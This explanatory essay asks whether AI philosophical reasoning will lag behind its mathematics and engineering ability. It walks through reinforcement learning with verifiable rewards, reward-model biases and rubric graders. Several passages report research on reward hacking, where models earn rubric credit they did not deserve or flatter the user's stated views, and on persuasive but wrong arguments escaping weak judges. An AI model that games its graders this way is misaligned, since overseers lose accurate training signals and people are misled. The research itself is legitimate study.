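# Whether AI philosophical competence will lag behind its scientific and engineering capabilities

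## Philosophical competence and what it would mean for it to lag

An AI system's philosophical competence is how well it reasons about philosophical problems, such as what makes an action right or whether a machine could be conscious. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and digital currency, has long asked whether this competence will keep pace with AI's ability in science and engineering. The question became more pressing in 2026. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for a century or longer, but Strohmaier (2026) wrote in *AI for Philosophy* in October that there was still no well-documented instance of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

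The "gap" is the amount by which a system's philosophical competence falls short of its ability in science and engineering, each measured against human experts. People who expect a lag mostly point to how developers train these systems. A computer can automatically check whether a proof or a program is correct, which lets developers grade a model's attempts on a vast scale, but it can't check arguments about free will that way. Doubters reply that reasoning is general, and that a system able to settle hard questions in number theory will have much the same ability in ethics.

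### Reasoning, recall and good behaviour

A model that has read most of what philosophers have published can report their positions accurately and still reason badly. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains a small example about the doctrine that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A mock refutation has two premises, that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports a belief. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

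Three human raters gave the critic's objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, on the grounds that the argument committed a well-known fallacy. The model recalled the textbook point but applied it to the wrong premise. The case illustrates the distinction, but it is poor evidence about current systems because Opus 4 is now an old model.

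Fluent writing is a separate matter too. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on a batch of AI-written proofs, which Moshkovitz found too badly written to read without AI help and nonetheless full of things to learn. In mathematics a result survives bad prose because the proof can be checked. A reader of philosophy has little except the prose to go on, and a smooth paragraph can carry a weak step past almost anyone. (Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, finds AI prose painful, but thinks this matters little where the work consists of formalising theories and hunting for counterexamples.)

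Philosophical competence is also different from good behaviour. A model may refuse to help with a crime and follow its developer's rules without being able to judge whether those rules are right. A skilled reasoner about ethics may still behave badly, as people often have. The two might even conflict. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which they consider an essential philosophical skill.

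All this assumes that "better" and "worse" mean something in philosophy, which not everyone accepts. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, published by the research group AI Impacts, argues that philosophy and wisdom are hard to automate because they lack usable definitions. Cooper and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to judge arguments rather than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes that the right action is always the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, and Bob objects that her theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about Alice's theory can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. Competence in this sense means handling arguments well, and it leaves open whether someone who does so also arrives at the truth.

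### Questions with no agreed check

Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" if, roughly, people have no realistically accessible true answer to compare proposals with and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The last condition excludes matters of taste.

Philosophers have no procedure for settling some questions, and a clear example is whether utilitarianism is the best theory of ethics. They have argued over it for more than two centuries without resolving it, though they have learned a good deal about what the theory implies and where it runs into problems.

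The Riemann hypothesis is just as clearly non-conceptual. It is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function, closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero. Nobody knew whether it was true when Cooper and colleagues classed it as non-conceptual in September 2025, but that didn't affect the classification, since mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof.

Many questions of practical importance are partly mathematical and partly conceptual. Choosing a voting rule, for example, raises the mathematical question of whether a given list of requirements is self-contradictory, and theorists have proved famous impossibility theorems showing that some lists are. It also raises the conceptual questions of which requirements the rule should meet and whether a formal condition captures what people mean by "fair". An AI system strong in mathematics and weak in philosophy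 could prove many impossibility theorems and still give poor advice on which requirement to drop.

### Training and benchmarks in outline

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, or agents that developers build around them. A developer first *pretrains* the model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts each next fragment, and after each batch of predictions a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning this way, because they all help with prediction. The text presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, as Cooper and colleagues note, and a model learns to continue either.

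Further training makes the predictor useful. Developers train the model to imitate sample conversations and to give answers that people prefer. For mathematics and code, they can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens those that pass an automatic check. Strohmaier thinks that some philosophers' scepticism rests on ignoring these later stages and picturing a machine that draws only on the text it learned to predict. That picture is out of date, but Strohmaier concedes that developers have not specialised the systems for philosophical innovation.

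Researchers track the results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models face the same test. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs one made up of unsolved mathematical problems. *About FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark's makers sort the problems into tiers of significance using mathematicians' opinions. Expert judgement is therefore needed even here, but only to decide how much a solution would matter, because mathematicians already know how to settle whether it is correct. A benchmark for conceptual questions would have to rely on judgement for both significance and correctness.

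### Four things "lag" can mean

The claim that AI philosophy lags behind AI science could mean any of four things. On a given date, AI systems may compare less well with human philosophers than with human scientists (*level*). They may reach some standard, such as that of the best human experts, some years later in philosophy than in science (*delay*). Their philosophical competence may improve more slowly than their scientific competence (*growth*). Or it may never rise above a certain point, however far AI science advances (*ceiling*).

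Even if AI ability in philosophy stays a fixed number of years behind its ability in science, the gap in level widens whenever progress speeds up. Let S(t) be AI ability in science at time t, measured against human experts, and P(t) the same for philosophy, so that the gap is S(t) − P(t). If philosophy follows exactly the same path as science, d years behind, then P(t) = S(t − d), and the gap is S(t) − S(t − d), or roughly d times the yearly rate of progress.

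According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant to be within reach of only top human experts. A field eighteen months behind mathematics would still have been at the equivalent of high-school exercises at that point.

If AI's philosophical competence had some kind of head start, it could grow more slowly than its mathematical competence for a while before anyone saw it fall behind. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people mocked the leading models a few years ago because they could not multiply numbers consistently. Those same models could already produce a passable summary of Kant.

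The arguments about AI rely on different kinds of lag. The worry about safety requires a gap in level only during the years when people hand AI systems decisions that involve philosophical questions, so a delay of a few years would be enough if it fell in that period. The argument from automatic checking is mainly about growth. It leads to a gap in level unless something offsets it, and the obvious candidate is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Dai doubts that scientific methods will work for philosophy, which suggests a longer delay, and perhaps even a ceiling for systems built with present methods. None of these arguments depends on the much stronger claim that every possible AI system has such a ceiling, which would be hard to establish with any test available today.

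An optimist could expect superintelligent AI to be good at philosophy and still accept that there is a large gap between AI's philosophical competence and its scientific and engineering capabilities in 2026. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers the possibility of "philosophical competence by default", in which whatever makes a system superintelligent also lets it work out the answers to philosophical questions. The essay recommends work on AI for philosophy to bring about such competence sooner.

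### Where the worry came from

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) describes repeatedly asking where the things that seemed to work came from. An interest in science led Dai to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, and then to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so by about the age of thirty-five Dai had reached metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical problems should be solved. Dai also thought it might turn out to be very important for the AI systems people build to be philosophically competent.

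The writings on the subject run from 2010 to the present, with a cluster between December 2018 and August 2019. The tone of Dai's 2023 essay is somewhat bewildered. Dai had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk that could be found and had not heard the problem mentioned once. The essay also reports the views of four unnamed acquaintances. One would leave the philosophy to digital copies of human minds, which this person expected to become possible soon after the first advanced AI, if that AI was aligned with human wishes. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent and thought the job would not be very hard. The other two took the problem seriously but were busy with other things.

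A commenter on the essay objected that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, so building a company might be a good way to get better at philosophy. The commenter also suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai asked for examples of the first idea working, and agreed that the second was possible and that more people should study it. This second possibility bears on the definition above. If no way of doing philosophy is correct, an AI system can still fall short of human experts by those experts' own standards, but it is less clear what harm the shortfall would do.

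In January 2024, Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compared AI philosophy to AI-generated hands, then a notorious weak point of image generators. In a short note from about October 2025, Cleo Nardo asked readers to imagine humanity with the science and technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460. Several governments had nuclear weapons by 1960, whereas in 1460 the classic defences of religious toleration had not been written and probability theory was about two centuries away. Nardo did not think such an outcome likely by default, and leaned towards the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is one science among others. In a longer version published on 20 April 2026, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Nardo (2026) judges Dai more likely to be right than Williamson, though without confidence.

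Nardo's comparison is about a civilisation, whereas the gap defined earlier is within an AI system. Human philosophers could in principle keep a civilisation's philosophy moving while its machines did only the science. But they would work at human speed, and the more of a society's research AI systems do, the more closely its strengths will follow those of the AI systems. By June 2026 the worry had a wider audience, and Forethought had asked Dai in an interview whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

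### Mathematics and philosophy in late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. It had posed about 4,000 open problems to a model, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts results on 372 of them, of which 63% are full solutions and 27% solve special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing. For 42% of the problems OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Within four days three proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. This speed of correction is one difference from philosophy, where a flawed argument can stay in circulation for decades.

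Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages and that he gave it up as unreadable. In early December, djbinder described the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems and could find no precedent for this in the history of science.

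Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis holds, though Brumfiel (2026) wonders in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* whether anyone will ever understand why. Philosophy has hardly any results that are known to be true but not understood. A 250,000-page argument that utilitarianism is true, which no person could follow and no program could check, would persuade nobody and probably should not.

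As far as anyone has shown, Strohmaier is right that AI has not solved any philosophical problems, but this is weaker evidence about its philosophical ability than it seems. Human philosophers seldom solve problems either, and most professionals would have solved none in 2026. Cooper and colleagues point out that few of the large debates have ever been settled. When a question does become tractable, it tends to leave philosophy and join another field, as much of physics did. Strohmaier also says that few people have seriously used current AI on philosophical problems so far, and is optimistic about what it could do.

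Some philosophical questions have answers that could be counted. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site *Daily Nous*, lists several: whether an argument is valid, whether a principle is compatible with a given judgement, and which theory of one thing fits best with a theory of another and with current science. Weinberg expects some future AI to answer these well. It is less certain that philosophers would credit it with doing philosophy. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a three-year study of sixteen philosophy scholars who, as they came to recognise the formal competence of generative AI, drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as philosophical thinking. The sample is small, and the finding does not show whether the scholars were changing their criteria to exclude AI or had learned from experience where the systems fall short.

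The most ambitious attempt since Strohmaier wrote is Pensatura, which Clay presented on 2 November in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026). Clay and Caleb Ontiveros designed it to split a philosophical question into tasks for AI models, which investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It is also meant to keep the results so that later inquiries can challenge or extend them. It uses Lean to check any arguments that can be formalised. Pensatura is a working prototype and for now takes only philosophical questions about AI research.

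## How training on checkable answers favours science and engineering

Lean can check only the part of Pensatura's work that its builders manage to formalise. Developers face the same limit, on a far larger scale, when they train the language models that such systems use. For philosophy, they need a substitute for the automatic checks they use in mathematics and programming, and the available substitutes have known faults.

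### One update, step by step

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The model is old by now, but its central formula is still in use, for instance in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). (RLVR is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

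A program picks a question whose answer it can check, and the model writes a group of answers, sixteen for R1-Zero. The program then gives each answer a reward, r. For a mathematics problem with a definite solution, it compares the model's final answer with the correct one. It tests code by running it, and it could check a formal proof with Lean. In the simplest version, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

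Training depends on how each answer compares with the rest of its group. The program computes this comparison, called the advantage, as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If Lean accepts two of eight attempts at a theorem, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

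The program now adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage. For each answer, the program tries to increase the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, where clip(ρ) is ρ confined to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε for some chosen ε. A correct proof has a positive A, so the update raises its ρ, but raising ρ beyond 1 + ε brings no further gain. Another term penalises the model for differing too much from a reference copy of itself. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

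Training gives every part of a successful attempt the same credit, including pointless detours. But over many questions, helpful habits such as rechecking a calculation appear more often in correct attempts than in failed ones, so training strengthens them on balance.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If exactly one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success especially strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias of the method, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

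During training, R1-Zero's score on a selective American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Guo and colleagues gave it no human solutions to imitate at this stage. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and sixteen answers per question, so about 5.3 million answers were marked without anyone having to read them.

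Guo and colleagues attribute the success to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively, but warn that progress may be slower on tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

Some parts of science and engineering benefit more from this training than others, because a check must be fast as well as reliable to be run millions of times. R1-Zero also did very well on graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry, but those were exam questions with known answers, and a laboratory experiment can take months to produce a result. In software, Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on larger engineering tasks because each evaluation took too long, and the finished model, R1, improved little on its predecessor at those tasks.

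### The same update on Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields a thousand dollars more, yet players who take only the closed box nearly always leave much richer than those who take both. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969.

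Suppose a model writes eight answers to Newcomb's problem, and a developer rewards those that conclude "take one box". This would be a bad check even if one-boxing is right. There are only two options, so a poor argument has a good chance of reaching the favoured one, and the training update would then strengthen it as much as a good argument. In mathematics, a bad argument rarely reaches the right number.

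So a person or a reward model has to supply r by judging the quality of each answer. If two answers score 8 out of ten and the other six score 4, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 1.73, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. These advantages are the same as for the theorem, so training pushes the model towards the two favoured answers as strongly as it did towards the two valid proofs.

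A much smaller difference in scores would have had the same effect. If the grader had given the two answers 6.1 and the rest 6.0, dividing by the standard deviation would again have produced +1.73 and −0.58. Because the formula keeps only the relative differences between scores, a grader's slight preference can affect an update as much as a proof checker's verdict.

The two answers may have scored higher because they contained better arguments, or because they were longer, sounded more certain, or sided with whatever the user seemed to believe. A grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of questions, but a consistent preference for confident answers does not, and the model becomes steadily better at satisfying it.

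### What reward models favour

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer in each pair labelled. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, an answer with score r₁ is preferred to one with score r₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If the labellers usually chose the longer answer because it was more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward thoroughness or just length, since both fit the labels.

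To build a preference score for training DeepSeek's R1, Guo and colleagues had another model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and discarded the close calls. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. This left 66,000 pairs. Even so, they used the score only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on it could lead to "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. For the same reason, they avoided learned reward models entirely for mathematics and code.

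*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, bullet points and agreement with the user among the features that reward models overvalue. The problem persists in better models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a standard ranking. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy in scoring those answers above incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also favoured wrong answers without the hedge over the same answers with it.

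To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without a suggested answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models switched to the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The oldest of the five models favoured padded answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. Their developers had apparently overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity. The same method failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

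Correcting one bias in a reward can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised a small model for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They reviewed thirty published methods for correcting reward biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can never supply that evidence, so someone has to examine what the model writes after training on the corrected reward.

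These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that the reward models were wrong. If a reward model gives a higher score to a response that agrees with a user's belief in free will, there is no known answer to check the score against. A researcher could still have the model score the same argument twice, changing only the user's stated opinion, and see whether the score changes. This would reveal a bias towards the user's opinion, but not what score the argument deserved.

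### Rubrics and model judges

Developers have tried to make open-ended grading more like checking. The most popular method is to use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria often written for a single question. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. A rubric for Newcomb's problem might give two points for presenting the argument for taking both boxes, two for presenting the argument for taking one, and one for describing the predictor correctly.

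*EvoRS* (2026) reports that researchers began with broad principles, moved on to rubrics for particular questions, and now often revise the rubrics during training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. Rubrics can even improve training in mathematics, by penalising spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

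In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed study of how such training goes wrong. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong language model grading its answers against the rubrics. At regular points, they asked a panel of three leading models whether the small model deserved credit for the criteria on which it had just begun to earn it. With the weak grader, the share of new credit that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

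The graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, merely hinted at a required claim, or was on the right topic but did not make the required point. A lenient philosophy tutor makes the same mistakes. They matter more in philosophy than in most subjects because a single qualification often separates a good objection from a bad one.

Accurate grading did not fully solve the problem either. On medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model 85.8% of the time when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original 78.4% of the time when it compared them without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

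Mahmoud and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something and less than 9% to avoiding faults or getting things right. It is easy to list what an answer about Newcomb's problem should mention, but nobody can list all the ways it might equivocate or beg the question. A model trained on the rubric above could earn full marks by setting out both arguments neatly, without identifying where they conflict.

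The main results come from one small model, with one training run in each condition, though two larger models showed the same growth in undeserved credit when Mahmoud and colleagues trained them on medical questions with the weak grader. The final judges were language models with their own biases, and none of the questions were philosophical. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four-fifths on scientific ones. Someone who expects graders to keep improving could reasonably think the problem is going away, at least in fields where accurate criteria exist.

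Another approach is to have a second model criticise an answer before a judge scores it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. The judge was scored on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally. Adding a critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two.

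Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it strengthens flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a good answer only wastes it. But the critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The first condition is easy to test on a programming problem. For a dispute in ethics, a developer would need an independent way to establish that the critic was better than the judge, which is what was missing to begin with. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to fields like ethics.

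### Whether judging philosophy is easier than producing it

Using rubrics and critics to get more out of a grader makes sense only if grading is easier than doing the work, which it often is. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike points out that sports fans can tell which side is playing better without being able to play that well, and that people can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Leike led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Leike (2022) defended the company's plan to have AI systems do much of that research, partly on the grounds that people could evaluate the results more easily than they could produce them.

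In a discussion of the post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, Dai replied that some alignment research involves solving philosophical problems, and asked whether Leike expected to automate philosophy too. The answer was that there was less reason for optimism about philosophy, because "in philosophy evaluation is often much harder" and perhaps not always easier than generation. It is much easier to picture an AI system writing a charismatic, persuasive manifesto that is very hard to refute than to picture the equivalent for a claim about mathematics or algorithms. The answer is almost certainly Leike's, since Dai had asked the post's author and the reply is written as the author's.

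This was a notable concession, since Leike's plan depended on evaluation, but he did not think it made the plan unworkable. He thought people might have to solve only a few new philosophical problems to prevent the worst failures, and some of those could wait. Dai's main fear was that training would seem to work while persuasive but mistaken arguments were winning people over. Something similar happened in the experiments with weak rubric graders, where the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, though the researchers there had a better judge to consult.

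In a later online discussion, one participant compared philosophy to chess. Confirming that a chess move is the best is no easier than finding it, because the player has to consider every reply, then every answer to each reply, and so on. Philosophical argument may have the same structure, where an argument is good if every objection to it has a reply that survives all further objections. Judging an argument properly would then mean exploring the whole tree of possible debate.

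Another participant suspected that all useful knowledge is far easier to verify in retrospect than to acquire, and asked for a counterexample. The participant argued that if the only reason to believe a move in a game is best is that someone has tried all the others, the belief doesn't generalise to other positions and is not much use. The participant also thought that endless arguments and counterarguments hardly counted as philosophical progress.

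The chess comparison works best for final verdicts. Perhaps no one can certify that an argument for utilitarianism would survive every possible objection. But a judge can often reject an argument after seeing one good objection, just as a chess player can reject a move after seeing the reply that loses the queen. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases in which someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. Most philosophers who read it soon agreed that the standard definition of knowledge had a serious problem, and they didn't need to have found the cases themselves to see it.

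Some philosophical work is much easier to judge than to produce. Finding counterexamples is the clearest case, and training could probably reward it with some success. Constructive work, such as a new theory of consciousness, is harder to reward, because a judge who finds no objection may be missing one that nobody has thought of yet. Even with counterexamples, the judge has to share the intuition that the case relies on. Most readers shared Gettier's intuition that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, but readers of Newcomb's problem disagree about whether to take one box or both.

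Even if judging is easier throughout philosophy, it still has to be quick enough to use in training. Cooper and colleagues rated objections to philosophical arguments by hand, and each rating took 5 to 15 minutes even when the texts were short. Their collection has 1,458 ratings of 951 objections, and one person supplied about two-thirds of the ratings. At five minutes per answer, one person working full-time would need more than two hundred years to mark as many answers as R1-Zero produced in training.

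Developers would therefore use the human ratings to train or test a model that does most of the grading, which would bring back all the errors described above. It would also make progress partly circular, because a model's training in philosophy can be only about as good as the philosophical judgement of the model that grades it. Progress is still possible if models judge arguments better than they construct them, because a grader can then improve the model it trains, and that model may later become a better grader. But each round of training may also pass on the grader's blind spots. In mathematics, a proof checker avoids this circularity because it rejects an invalid proof regardless of how models grade it.

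### Bad philosophy in the training text

Some of the gap may also come from pretraining, before any training on checkable answers. Someone who had tried to use language models for formal philosophy reported that they were surprisingly bad at it, even at parts that look mathematical, such as inventing proofs and finding counterexamples. The lack of automatic checking seemed to explain only some of this, since the models were already good at mathematics and more of that ability should have carried over. The same person suggested that the pretraining text was another cause, because it contains little bad mathematical reasoning and a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning.

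Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of bad text as much as of good text. If most arguments about free will on the internet are muddled, a muddled continuation is usually the better prediction. People write bad mathematics too, in student homework and amateur proofs of famous conjectures, but probably much less of it, and readers agree more quickly on what is wrong with it.

Poor philosophical writing in the training data might do little lasting harm, however, because a capable model learns to predict a careless forum post differently from a careful journal article, and later training can push it towards the careful kind of writing. Cooper and colleagues expect stronger models to have more philosophical ability but think it may take some effort to draw out. On this view, bad philosophy in the training data affects a model's default behaviour more than its ability.

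In the later stages of training, the automatic check penalises a model's bad habits in mathematics, whatever their origin. In philosophy, the grader may have learned from the same text as the model and may not recognise its bad habits as bad. The two explanations would then reinforce each other, and it would be hard to tell from a finished model how much each had contributed.

Experiments could separate the effect of poor pretraining text from the effect of training on checkable answers. Philosophers and mathematicians could rate random passages from their fields in a pretraining collection to find out whether the philosophy is worse, and by how much. Researchers could then pretrain two small models on equal amounts of text, removing the worst philosophy from one model's data and the same amount of unrelated text from the other's, and compare how well the models judge arguments that experts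 have already rated. If bad text is an important cause, the model trained without the worst philosophy should do clearly better.

Researchers could add a large amount of bad mathematics to a third model's training text. If the model got worse at mathematics and then recovered under training with automatic checks, that would suggest that philosophy lags mostly because no similar training corrects the bad reasoning models learn from text. The experiment also requires sorting good philosophy from bad, which is difficult because the judgement needed is scarce. Sorting by source, separating journals and reference works from open forums, would be crude but would not depend on a language model's opinion of the arguments.

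## What developers have reason to train for

A developer could buy better philosophical writing for pretraining, pay experts to rate arguments and build more careful graders. How much it does will depend partly on what it expects to gain, and so far the gains from training models to write software are much easier to see.

### The return on coding agents

OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures estimate the value of the usage, not revenue, and a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. But $2,400 a day comes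 to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days, which gives some idea of what a company with similar needs might spend.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

Better coding agents help a developer build its next model too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. So a developer that improves its models' engineering can earn more from customers and speed up its own research. It is not obvious that improving their understanding of free will would do either.

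### The tests in launch announcements

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter essay about work that has no automatic test, that every model launch of 2026 up to September came with a benchmark chart. Parekh complains that buyers can learn from very few of the charts whether a model will be better at their jobs.

Google's comparison table for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is an older but typical example. The table covers tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, tool use, visual puzzles, factual recall, handling long documents and running a simulated vending-machine business. No test is specifically about philosophy, though two general exams include some philosophy questions. These have fixed answers, so they mostly test knowledge of what philosophers have said.

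A published test changes what developers work on. When competitors' scores appear side by side, a low score gives staff a definite target. They can buy or generate practice tasks that resemble the test, train on them, and soon see whether it helped. Once most models score near the top, someone writes a harder test and the process starts again. Developers have no such target for a skill that nobody measures, and they might not notice if an update made their model worse at it.

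One prominent evaluation in 2026 included philosophy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. In one task, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

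METR chose these tasks because they need the kind of judgement that would matter for automating AI research. This gives developers a commercial reason to care how well a model handles philosophical arguments, and probably a stronger one than interest in philosophy for its own sake. If METR repeats the task with later models, developers will also have a score to improve.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. They propose, more broadly, that researchers measure and report this whole uneven profile. Including philosophy in the profile would put developers under a little of the pressure they already feel to raise coding scores. It could also do harm if the philosophy test were bad, because developers would train for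 whatever the test rewarded.

### Uneven ability within engineering

AI's engineering ability varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

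Ease of checking does not seem to fully explain this difference of 54 percentage points within one company's technical work. Programmers can test serving code and measure its speed, whereas noticing that a training run is going wrong takes some judgement, yet the score for serving code was lower. Serving code may be harder because it has to work with a large existing system, and a full-scale test of it may be slow and expensive. Whatever the reason, since scores vary this much within technical work, a low score in philosophy need not mean that philosophy is a special case.

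OpenAI estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from improved ability.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most attempts to measure AI's progress towards automating AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their first tests on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by agents built on leading models.

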